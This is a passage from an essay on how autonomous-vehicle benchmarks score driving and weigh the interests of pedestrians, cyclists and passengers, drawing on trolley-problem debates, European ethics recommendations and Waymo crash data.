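The designers could add a term for the pedestrian's progress, worth 1 if the AV stops and 0.2 if it squeezes past. With a weight of 5, the same as the passenger's progress, stopping would score 0.82 and squeezing past 0.76. With a weight of 2, the same as comfort, stopping would score 0.79 and squeezing past would again score higher, at 0.89. Stopping scores higher only if the weight is above 3.75. Leaving the term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which is as much a judgement about the pedestrian as any other weight.

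Results for real drivers suggest that this matters in practice. The human drivers in NAVSIM's test set scored 94.8 out of 100 and lost almost all their points on progress, where they scored 87.5%. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at scenes where human drivers scored badly and found that the drivers had often slowed down or moved slightly out of their lane for good reasons.

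### CARLA, Bench2Drive and SafeBench

The leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, comes closer to scoring what an AV does to other people's time. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the latest version, gives this formula for each route:

driving score = percentage of route completed / (1 + sum of penalties)

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.0 |
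| Collision with another vehicle | 0.7 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |
| Driving too slowly for nearby traffic, for each quarter of the route | up to 0.4 |

Exceeding the time limit in a scenario that can block the AV also carries a penalty of 0.4. The list does not distinguish collisions by fault. The rule on emergency vehicles protects an ambulance crew and their patient from delay, and the rule on slow driving mainly benefits the drivers behind. The list has no similar rule for pedestrians or cyclists whom the AV delays.

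Because the penalties add up, the formula can penalize slow driving more than hitting a pedestrian, though presumably nobody at CARLA thinks slow driving is worse. An AV that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 / 2, or 50. An AV that hits nobody but incurs the maximum penalty for slowness in three of the four quarters scores 100 / 2.2, or 45. If the first AV hits a second pedestrian, it loses only 17 more points.

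According to *DriveDPO* (2025), Bench2Drive, another simulation benchmark, has two official measures, a driving score that combines route completion with penalties and a success rate. A route counts as a success if the AV finishes it in time without any traffic violation. Bench2Drive reports efficiency and comfort separately, which avoids having to weigh them against the rest. But a route doesn't count as a success if the AV illegally crosses a line, whether to save time or to give a cyclist more room.

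An older benchmark included manners by name. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, tested AVs in 2,352 dangerous scenarios and added up ten measures:

| Group | Measures | Relative weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision rate | 5 |
| Safety | Red lights run, stop signs run, distance off the road | 1 |
| Functionality | Route following, route completion, time taken | 0.5 |
| Etiquette | Acceleration, turning rate, lane invasions | 0.2 |

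Collision rate makes up half of the total score, and the three etiquette measures together make up 6%. Two of those three, acceleration and turning rate, measure how smooth the ride is. Only the third, lane invasions, directly concerns anyone outside the car.

SafeBench also adds its component scores together, whereas NAVSIM uses multiplication. In SafeBench, a gain for the passenger can therefore offset harm to someone else. Cutting journey time by ten percentage points, relative to its maximum, offsets a one-percentage-point increase in the collision rate. NAVSIM's multiplication prevents this trade-off for collisions but allows it for near misses.

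### Asking people which trajectory is better

Some newer benchmarks rely on human judgement instead of a fixed formula. Waymo's end-to-end driving challenge, for planners that turn camera images directly into a trajectory, uses 4,021 segments of rare and difficult driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, explain how the rating works:

1. A trained rater finds the moment at which the driver has to make a decision, such as slowing down or giving way.
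2. The rater chooses three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of which must be good.
3. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more if there are several problems.
4. The AV's trajectory gets the points of the rated trajectory that it matches. Outside a tolerance zone the score falls quickly, to a minimum of 4.

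In 2025 Waymo ranked the entries by this score, averaged over 11 types of scenario. It held no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page.

The raters have no separate deduction for discourtesy. An AV that frightens a cyclist or makes a pedestrian wait loses points only if the rater sees this as a problem of safety or law. On the no-passing road, the AV would lose at most 1 point for inefficiency if it followed the cyclist, and 2 for illegality if it crossed the line. The scoring would therefore favor obeying the law over saving the passenger time, at least over five seconds. The result would be the same if the passenger had already spent five minutes behind the cyclist.

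The tolerance zone is also wide compared with the distances that matter to a cyclist. At 40 km/h or more, the AV can be a metre to either side of the rated trajectory after three seconds without losing points. If the rated trajectory passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres, a pass at half a metre could score the same.

Poutine, the best of the planners that Xu and colleagues at Waymo discuss in detail, scored 7.99 out of 10. Its developers had used the rating score as a reward in training. Training on a score makes gaps in it more serious, because the planner can learn to exploit them.

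Song and colleagues asked more directly which of two trajectories people prefer. They collected 5,730 pairs from NAVSIM, each containing the human driver's trajectory and an alternative. In some pairs, keeping to the lane conflicted with making progress. In the others, the trajectories differed only in progress, and the human driver had made less. The paper's main author labelled the 1,166 test pairs. The team then trained DriveCritic, a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both images and text), to predict the preferred trajectory.

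| Method | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Extended NAVSIM score | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 without special training | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

When two trajectories differed only in progress, the NAVSIM score had to favour the faster one, but the annotator preferred the slower one in 304 of 503 pairs. This supports the suspicion that the score rewards progress too much in such scenes. It does not show how often the score is wrong in general, because Song and colleagues looked for scenes where it might fail. They also used only one annotator, so it is unknown how far others would agree. The annotator chose the human driver's trajectory in 78% of all test pairs, so the labels largely reward driving as the human did.

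*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A vision-language model selects the rules relevant to a scene, and ordinary code then calculates the score from those rules. For example, when a car moves into the opposite lane to get round roadworks, the model can drop the lane-keeping rule.

For training and testing, human annotators judged whether the driving in 33,577 two-second samples was reasonable in its context. Sun and colleagues measured how often each method scored a reasonable sample higher than an unreasonable one, where guessing would achieve 50%. DriveJudge reached 79% and the extended NAVSIM score 58%. In choosing between two trajectories, DriveJudge agreed with the human label 83% of the time and DriveCritic 76%.

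DriveJudge's rules all come from NAVSIM, however, so the model can remove a rule but cannot add an interest that NAVSIM leaves out. In the example with the van, dropping the progress rule would at best produce a tie between stopping and squeezing past. Preference labels could in principle reflect the pedestrian's interest, because an annotator may choose the trajectory that is better for her. But a label records only which trajectory the annotator preferred, not who lost out or by how much.

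### The case for simple scores

A fixed formula has advantages over human or AI judges. Anyone can recalculate a NAVSIM score, see which term lowered it and argue about that term. A formula is also unaffected by the order in which trajectories are presented, whereas DriveCritic made the same choice only 82% of the time when Song and colleagues swapped the two trajectories. However, Cao and colleagues warn that a newer version of a software library can affect a formula's results, so they recommend an official leaderboard.

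Published formulas are also easier to repair. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by a penalty factor for every infraction. Some teams found that their AVs scored better by stopping early than by driving on and risking more infractions, so CARLA changed the formula to remove this advantage. With a learned judge, it would have been harder to work out why stopping scored so well.

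The exact weights may matter less than expected. In the first NAVSIM challenge, the top three entries kept their places when all the terms in the average had equal weight. When Sun and colleagues rescored eight planners with DriveJudge, only two adjacent planners swapped ranks. Across 83 planners, scores on NAVSIM's two-stage test accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores from longer interactive simulations.

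These checks are reassuring about the terms that NAVSIM contains, but they don't justify leaving others out. Weighting the terms equally still gives the pedestrian's time a weight of zero, and the longer simulations measure much the same things as NAVSIM. A score could include the pedestrian's time and still be simple, because a pedestrian's lost seconds are as easy to calculate as an AV's progress, provided that the simulated pedestrian can stop and wait.

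## Which everyday situations should such a test contain?

In the van example, the pedestrian loses three seconds and gets a fright. In a typical version of the trolley problem for cars, by contrast, an AV with failed brakes can either run over five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its only passenger. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much engineers can learn from such cases, and the answer affects what a benchmark should contain.

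### The objections to trolley cases

In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, the philosopher Himmelreich recalls joining a group of engineers at Stanford and expecting to discuss whose life a car should save. The engineers wanted to know how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he thought was an easy question. By 2018, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, he had come to think that ordinary situations were harder and more important than trolley cases.

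One of his four objections is that a trolley case requires both a crash that the AV cannot avoid and control over who gets hurt, which rarely occur together. If the brakes have failed, other systems may well have failed too. If the car works and is going slowly enough to leave time for a choice, its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, while a pedestrian might not survive being hit. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car has hardly any time to steer. Davnall (2019) goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, arguing that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know.

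He also objects that trolley cases suit only cars whose software applies an explicit rule, such as "save the greater number". Many planners learn from examples instead, and their engineers cannot tell from an answer to a trolley case which examples to use.

Another objection to trolley cases is that they elicit individuals' views of what is right, whereas the problem is political. People disagree deeply about such choices but still have to share the same roads, so they need rules they can accept despite the disagreement.

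Finally, an answer to a trolley case may not carry over to real traffic, where an AV has only probabilities to work with. Krügel and Uhl (2024) give an example in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Someone who wants to minimise harm will prefer one certain death to two, but may not prefer a one-in-two risk of one death to a one-in-three risk of two deaths. The first risk has a lower expected number of deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but the second has a higher chance that nobody dies. For similar reasons, Goodall (2016) had already proposed treating AV ethics as risk management in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*.

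Himmelreich's objections don't depend on trolley cases being rare. With enough cars on the road, rare events happen, and engineers have to program the cars to do something.

Himmelreich's positive argument rests on specificity and scale. A human driver understands "slow down near the crosswalk" without further explanation, but an engineer has to specify how much, and the answer depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are at that time of day. Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy" because the engineer's decision applies to every car with that software at every crosswalk.

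### The reply: trolley cases spread over a fleet

The best-known research on trolley cases for cars is the Moral Machine, a website that a group of psychologists and computer scientists launched in June 2016. Visitors see two pictures and choose what the AV should do. In one scenario, it can either hit three adults and a dog crossing on a red light or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger, a female athlete. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports that the site collected some 40 million decisions. The answers differed between countries, for example on whether to put the young before the old.

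Critics objected to the whole exercise. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) reports John Harris's view that matters of life and death require slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts should make the rules, but reply that experts still need to know what the public thinks, if only to prepare for resistance to an unpopular rule.

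Three members of the group, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, answered the charge of irrelevance in 2019. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, they argue that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no way to choose when every trajectory is likely to hurt somebody. They develop the argument in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, where they argue that every complex manoeuvre slightly changes the chances of harm to passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. Nobody would notice the change on a single journey, but over thousands of cars and millions of miles it affects the number of deaths in each category of road user.

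Awad and colleagues call this the "statistical trolley problem". Their example is an AV in the middle lane with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. Moving away from the truck makes the passenger safer and the cyclist less safe. They then imagine two programs that are equally safe overall:

| Invented figures | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
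| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Program B saves 79 of the 80 passengers but only one of the 20 cyclists. Both groups are still safer than they were with conventional cars, so requiring AVs to be safer than human drivers for every group would not rule out Program B.

Regulators have faced such a trade-off before. Many banned bull bars, the metal frames that some owners fitted to the front of their cars, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether regulators should treat software the same way. If one car's accidents killed two pedestrians for every passenger killed, and another's killed seven, would society accept the difference?

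Both sides agree that small driving choices, repeated across a fleet, determine who gets hurt, and that engineers should not settle those choices alone. They still disagree about whether trolley cases are a good way to study those choices. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases as idealisations. As Nyholm explains the defence, a simplified dilemma can help people work out their priorities, just as physicists learn from the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly.

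In a survey, Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany an AV driving between two other road users and let them move it sideways. The overall risk of a collision was lowest in the middle and grew as the AV moved closer to either side, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the AV away from the car with more people in it, although this raised the overall risk of a crash. They moved it about as far when they had to imagine themselves inside the AV.

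Earlier surveys with trolley cases suggested that people want their own car to protect them above all. The German participants, however, accepted a small extra risk to themselves, and a follow-up with 108 of them showed that nearly all understood where their own risk was lowest. This supports Himmelreich's worry that answers about certain deaths do not carry over to small risks. But participants were only moving a slider on a picture, which put them at no real risk. The survey also removed the cyclist's main disadvantage, because a collision in it was as certain to kill car occupants as a cyclist. Participants gave a cyclist only marginally more room than a car with one occupant.

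A benchmark's scenarios should be ones a planner can drive, with many possible trajectories and uncertain outcomes. Trolley cases make poor test scenarios, though they may help people decide which interests should count for more.

### What a slower approach to a crosswalk buys

Suppose a parked lorry hides one end of a crosswalk on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The AV can drive at the limit or slow down in case someone steps out. Slowing down makes pedestrians safer but delays the passenger and the drivers behind.

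If the AV reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance in metres, with the speed in metres per second, is:

stopping distance = 0.5 × speed + speed² / (2 × 7)

The table applies this to an AV that covers the last 100 metres at a constant speed, ignoring the time it needs to slow down and speed up again:

| Speed | Time for 100 m | Delay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
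| 50 km/h | 7.2 s | None | 20.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 9.0 s | 1.8 s | 14.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 12.0 s | 4.8 s | 9.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 18.0 s | 10.8 s | 5.0 m |
| 5 km/h (walking pace) | 72.0 s | 64.8 s | 0.8 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, an AV doing 50 km/h is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it hits her. At 40 km/h it stops just short of her, and at 30 km/h almost six metres short.

Each further reduction in speed adds less safety and more delay. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance by 3.5 metres for each second of delay, compared with 1.8 metres from 40 to 30 km/h and 0.7 metres from 30 to 20 km/h. Himmelreich observes that no car moving faster than walking pace is certain to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but that walking pace is far too slow for people who have to get somewhere. Someone therefore has to choose how much risk to accept for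 a shorter journey, because physics can't settle that question.

Human drivers never have to weigh passengers' time against collisions when choosing their own approach, but whoever sets the speed for a fleet in effect decides how many hours to give up to prevent one collision. Suppose that in one out of every 10 million passes, a pedestrian steps out at a distance where an AV doing 30 km/h could stop and one doing 50 km/h could not. With one passenger in each car, the lower speed then adds 10 million × 4.8 seconds, or about 13,300 hours, of travel time for each collision it prevents. If the pedestrian appears once in a million passes, the figure falls to about 1,300 hours.

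Engineers cannot avoid the decision by copying human drivers, because human drivers do not treat all pedestrians alike. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as white ones, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. Liability law could add another bias. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the victim's income, so a manufacturer has a financial reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. A test could check for both biases by repeating the same crosswalk scenario with a different pedestrian or neighbourhood and seeing whether the AV's approach changes.

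### A catalogue of ordinary conflicts

Human driving tests leave out most situations where road users' interests conflict because examiners trust people to cope with them. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* argues that we probably should not assume that automated vehicles have the same common sense. In *More Than Trolleys*, Goodall (2019) looks for everyday situations in which safety, mobility and legality conflict, and suggests that regulators could use them to write performance requirements.

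The table lists seven candidate situations. For each, it gives one manoeuvre the AV might choose and shows whom that manoeuvre helps and whom it disadvantages.

| Situation | Possible manoeuvre | Who gains | Who loses | What is traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with a blocked view | Slow to 30 km/h | Pedestrians | Passenger, drivers behind | Time for safety |
| Left turn across traffic | Take a short gap | Passenger, drivers behind | Oncoming driver, pedestrians in the side road | Safety for time |
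| Between a truck and a cyclist | Move towards the cyclist | Passenger | Cyclist | One person's risk for another's |
| Merging | Enter a short gap | Passenger | Driver who has to brake | Comfort and safety for time |
| Picking up a passenger | Stop in the bike lane | Passenger | Cyclists | Cyclists' safety for convenience |
| Ambulance behind at a red light | Cross the stop line to let it through | Patient, ambulance crew | Lawmaker, anyone crossing ahead | Legality and some safety for time |
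| Fallen branch in the lane | Cross the solid line | Passenger, drivers behind | Lawmaker | Legality for time |

The left turn, in a country that drives on the right, shows that caution can also cause delay. Assume the turn takes four seconds and oncoming cars arrive at random, one every six seconds on average. An AV that accepts any gap of at least five seconds waits about 3 seconds on average and clears the path of the next car at least one second before that car arrives. An AV that accepts only gaps of at least eight seconds has a margin of at least four seconds but waits about 9 seconds on average. When traffic is twice as heavy, the average waits grow to about 8 and 32 seconds, and everyone queuing behind the AV waits as well.

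Merging shifts some of the burden to one particular driver. If an AV joins a motorway at 80 km/h, 20 metres in front of a car doing 100 km/h, the driver of that car has to brake at about 1.6 m/s² to stay five metres behind, assuming a one-second reaction. With a gap of 40 metres, 0.5 m/s² is enough. The AV could wait for the larger gap, but it might then run out of slip road and hold up the drivers behind it.

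An AV can also overreact to other drivers' manoeuvres. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stationary queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. An AV that always reacted would take evasive action many times a day, which Goodall considers impractical and dangerous.

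Choosing where to drive between a truck and a cyclist is the purest case of weighing one person's risk against another's, because the AV's position in the lane doesn't affect when it arrives. According to Krügel and Uhl, a Google patent describes a car that moves away from a large vehicle on one side even if this brings it closer to a small vehicle on the other. The patent also mentions keeping more distance from vulnerable road users, which conflicts with the first policy when the small vehicle is a bicycle. The patent shows that the company considered the idea, but not how its cars drive.

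When an AV picks someone up, the nearest legal space may be 80 metres away. Most people can walk there in about a minute, but a wheelchair user or someone with heavy luggage may find it much harder. Stopping in the bike lane instead forces cyclists to swerve into traffic, and stopping in the traffic lane delays drivers. A test that always used a healthy adult with no bags would underestimate how hard it is for some passengers to reach the legal space.

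The example of a branch blocking the road comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin, and Goodall repeats it. With no oncoming traffic, a reasonable person would cross the double yellow line to get round the branch, whereas a car programmed to obey the law would wait until someone cleared the road. The case resembles that of the slow cyclist, but here the only serious conflict is between the law and the people waiting. A benchmark with both cases could show whether an AV stays behind the cyclist because of the cyclist or only because of the line.

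The mix of situations matters because a planner could do well at crosswalks by always slowing down. At a left turn or on a slip road, slowing down delays other road users and sometimes endangers them. A test with only vulnerable pedestrians would therefore reward excessive caution. Scoring mainly on progress creates the opposite problem, because it rewards haste.

### Incidents in 2026

Events on American roads suggest that these conflicts occur in practice. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion piece on the transport news site Streetsblog, Tsipursky (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. But crash statistics do not cover robotaxis that block bike lanes, get in the way of emergency crews or pass school buses. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration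 (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for AVs.

A benchmark should include a stopped school bus. Passing it would save the robotaxi's passenger perhaps half a minute but put the children getting off at serious risk. American traffic laws require drivers to stop, so the right answer is clear. Such an easy scenario is useful because an AV that fails it has a basic fault, however it performs in harder ones.

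Emergencies are often less clear. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or an ambulance may need a robotaxi to move out of a junction where it would normally wait. Tsipursky wants manufacturers to list the conditions in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or with the safety of people outside the vehicle, and to demonstrate what the vehicle does in each. That would give regulators something close to the catalogue above. However, this is one commentator's proposal, and it requires safe behaviour without explaining how to judge a manoeuvre that helps one person and harms another.

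People also exploit AVs' caution. In September 2026, Carscoops' *Don’t Play Chicken With A Tesla Cybercab* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped. The man then ran alongside it and stepped in front of it again. A Jeep driver stuck behind the Cybercab had to change lanes to get past.

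Stopping was obviously right, but it let the man control the car and everyone it delayed. Game theorists have studied why pedestrians might step out more often once they know that a car will always yield. The incident also involves responsibility, which trolley cases usually leave out. As Nyholm recounts, the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm argue that people who create a danger through their own recklessness may fairly bear more of the risk than those who took care. On that view, the man who jumps out for fun has a weaker claim than a pedestrian on a crosswalk, at least to the Jeep driver's time. But a camera may not be able to distinguish him from someone who stumbled into the road, and a mistake could kill that person.

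### How often do such situations occur?

The case for testing ordinary situations depends partly on their being common, but the evidence for this is thin. Goodall calls the routine examples in *More Than Trolleys* "far more common" than life-or-death dilemmas, which is very plausible but doesn't give a rate. In the 2014 chapter, Goodall reasons that because Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, situations that call for ethical judgement should keep arising. Himmelreich likewise infers from the frequency of crosswalks and turns that small differences in driving will add up to many injuries. Neither argument is based on a count of how often people's interests conflict.

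Crash figures are almost no help in estimating how often drivers have to choose between arriving sooner and leaving a pedestrian more room. Goodall reports 73,000 American crashes with pedestrians in 2000. At 4.8 trillion kilometres driven a year, that is roughly one crash for every 66 million kilometres, although the two figures come from different years. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would take more than 4,000 years to cover that distance, but may pass a crosswalk with a blocked view every day.

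To count the choices directly, researchers would have to define when one has occurred. They could go through recorded driving and count every time an AV delayed someone by more than two seconds or passed a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare. The total would depend on the thresholds they chose and on whose interests they counted. If they included the lawmaker's interests, every empty junction with a stop sign would count as a conflict.

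The lack of measured rates for each situation matters most when a benchmark's designers combine the results into one number. An AV that handles crosswalks well but merges badly will score high if most scenarios involve crosswalks and low if most involve slip roads. Without those rates, the designers have no factual basis for choosing the mix, so separate results for each type of situation would be more informative than an average.

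## What ethical requirements should such a test meet?

To turn a slow cyclist or a blocked crosswalk into a test, somebody must decide what the AV may do there and whose interests may suffer as a result. In 2020 a group of fourteen European experts in law, philosophy and vehicle automation, appointed by the European Commission, recommended limits on such decisions. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the Moral Machine, chaired the group. Its twenty recommendations are not binding.

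### No group should end up worse off

The first recommendation in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) is that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, even if total injuries fall. This applies to each new model and each software update, so a manufacturer cannot offset an update that increases risk with the good record of its other cars. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for more injuries either.

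The following invented figures show why the total is not enough:

| Injuries per year | Human drivers | AVs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 800 | 350 | −56% |
| Pedestrians | 120 | 90 | −25% |
| Cyclists | 80 | 110 | +38% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **550** | **−45%** |

The AVs prevent 450 injuries a year, but they do not meet the recommendation if people cycle as much as before. If people cycle 50% more, 110 injuries are equivalent to about 73 at the old level of cycling, so the AVs meet it. Conversely, if AVs frighten cyclists off the road, injuries fall even though cycling is no safer. A test therefore needs to measure each group's risk per hour or per kilometre.

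The recommendation also affects how a benchmark may combine its measures. SafeBench lets a shorter journey offset a higher collision rate, a kind of compensation that Bonnefon and colleagues reject. A benchmark that followed their recommendation would report the risk to each group separately and fail any AV that exceeded the human level for any group.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in two papers against relying on totals. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they imagine total road deaths halving while pedestrian deaths double. They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must satisfy, with low overall risk as only one of them.

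Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add the legal argument that courts judge the particular case, so saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. They also show that an overall crash rate can make the software look safer than it is. Suppose AVs crash 10% less than the average car, but only because every AV has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person driving the same AV by hand might crash even less. A fair comparison would therefore give the human driver an equally well-equipped car.

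The main objection to protecting every group is that it can lead to more deaths. Some researchers argue that regulators should allow AVs as soon as they are even 10% safer than human drivers. In the invented city, keeping the AVs off the road for a year would spare 30 cyclists from injury, but 480 other people would suffer injuries that the AVs would have prevented. This objection is strong if the city must choose between these AVs and none. Often there is another option, such as a software update that gives cyclists more room, and failing a test gives the manufacturer a reason to write it. But if the update would take years, many more people would be injured while the rule kept the AVs off the road.

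How finely a test divides people into groups also matters. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, children, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing, among others. Suppose a regulator checks 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An AV exactly as safe as human drivers for all 20 would have a 64% chance of appearing worse for at least one. To avoid this, the test's designers need to choose the groups in advance and adjust for the number of comparisons.

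### Waymo's crashes by type of road user

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. According to Waymo's summary of the results (2025), its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

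Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The figures for human drivers include an upward correction because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The last column below removes that correction.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 89% |
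| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 80% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 73% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 23% |

On these figures, Waymo meets the European recommendation for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and would meet it even without the correction. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), considers the mileage large enough for direct comparisons of crash rates.

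The people inside the Waymo seem to gain more than those in other vehicles, a difference that would not be visible in a total. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself occur at a rate of 0.05 per million miles, 95% below the human benchmark of 1.06. For an airbag in any vehicle involved, the rate is 0.29 against a benchmark of 1.61. Subtracting the first two rates from the second two leaves crashes that set off airbags only in other vehicles, at 0.24 against 0.55, a reduction of 56%. This difference does not show that the software favours its passengers, because other drivers may cause crashes that it cannot prevent.

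Deaths are still too rare to compare by group. Koopman and Widen cite an American average of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had fewer than four deaths over the total distance Waymo has driven.

For other companies, even injury rates are hard to check. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explain that the public crash reports lack the mileage needed to calculate them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the American regulator. Its results point in the same direction as those of Kusano and colleagues, but it compares the mix of crash types and gives no rates.

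Injury data also leave out burdens such as a cyclist's unease when a vehicle follows closely. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise focus on physical harm and leave psychological harm to later work.

### Personal characteristics and vulnerability

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Koopman and Widen report that its ninth rule rejects offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash. The commission also opposed using characteristics such as age and gender to program crash avoidance. A 2021 German law made part of this binding. When an AV cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, its software may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

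The argument for the ban is that everyone has equal worth, which nobody may trade away for another goal. A manufacturer could not defend a car that protects the young at the expense of the old by pointing out that many participants in the Moral Machine experiment favored this.

The ban does not mean that an AV must drive in the same way near everyone. A simple formula shows the difference:

expected harm = chance of a collision × severity of injury × value placed on the person

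The ban requires value to be equal for everybody, but probability and severity can differ. If a child at the kerb has a one-in-1,000 chance of running out and an adult has a one-in-10,000 chance, the expected harm is ten times higher for the child, even with equal severity and equal value. An AV that slows down more for the child is responding to that higher risk.

Bonnefon and colleagues recommend extra care where a group suffers a disproportionate share of harm. If cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road but 12% of deaths, AVs could give them more space. The researchers write that this would correct an inequality without placing a higher value on cyclists' safety. Other road users may give up some of their safety gains, but the total harm they suffer must not rise above its current baseline. In the invented city, human drivers injured 800 car occupants, so injuries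 to occupants could rise from 350 to 400 if this protected cyclists.

The risk that a person creates is a separate matter, because it depends on conduct and not on who the person is. The German commission's ninth rule also protects people who do not benefit from the automation, such as a pedestrian on the pavement. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple way to apply this. Once an AV predicts that it will hurt someone, it may steer to reduce the harm, but not towards a person whom its current course would miss. It could not swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even to save several passengers. They concede that this will not always minimise casualties.

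Frailty makes it harder to separate vulnerability from personal characteristics, because an 80-year-old is more likely to die from a given impact than a 30-year-old. Giving the older person more room in ordinary traffic looks like the extra care that Bonnefon and colleagues want. But if a collision with one of the two becomes unavoidable, the same calculation would steer the AV towards the younger person because of their ages, which the German law appears to forbid. Bonnefon and colleagues would accept behaviour in such a crash that results from how the AV normally distributes risk, so their approach does not clearly prevent this. A benchmark of everyday situations can leave out unavoidable crashes, but its designers still have to specify whether frailty may affect the AV's safety margin.

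Test designers also need to choose their comparisons carefully. An AV that drives more slowly past a child than past an adult may just have predicted the child's behaviour well. Repeating a crosswalk scenario with a different pedestrian therefore reveals bias only if the movements stay identical and the pedestrians differ in a trait, such as skin colour, that should affect neither the chance nor the severity of a collision. If the AV consistently left less room for one pedestrian than for the other, the manufacturer would have to explain why. The pedestrian would be in the same danger whether the cause was poor detection or a deliberate choice.

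### When may an AV break a traffic rule?

According to Bonnefon and colleagues, traffic rules are "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves". Where following a rule would make the road less safe, they suggest that policymakers change the rule, have the AV hand the decision to a human, or let the AV break the rule if it can explain its decision afterwards and a court can review it. They do not accept comfort or efficiency as reasons for breaking a rule.

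In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed responses to a British consultation on whether AVs should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the kerb. On speeding, some respondents accepted no exceptions because they feared that any tolerance would become the limit in practice. Others would let an AV speed briefly, perhaps for no more than five or ten seconds, to finish overtaking and avoid an oncoming car, but not merely because a passenger asked.

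Most respondents would let an AV mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would let it do so at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. About a third would let it do so to keep traffic moving. Opponents pointed to the danger for people on the pavement, especially those who cannot easily see, hear or avoid a car.

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a rule in advance for every such case. They propose an "ethical goal function", which would work as follows:

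1. The government consults the public and defines a mathematical function that scores possible behaviour by how well it matches society's values.
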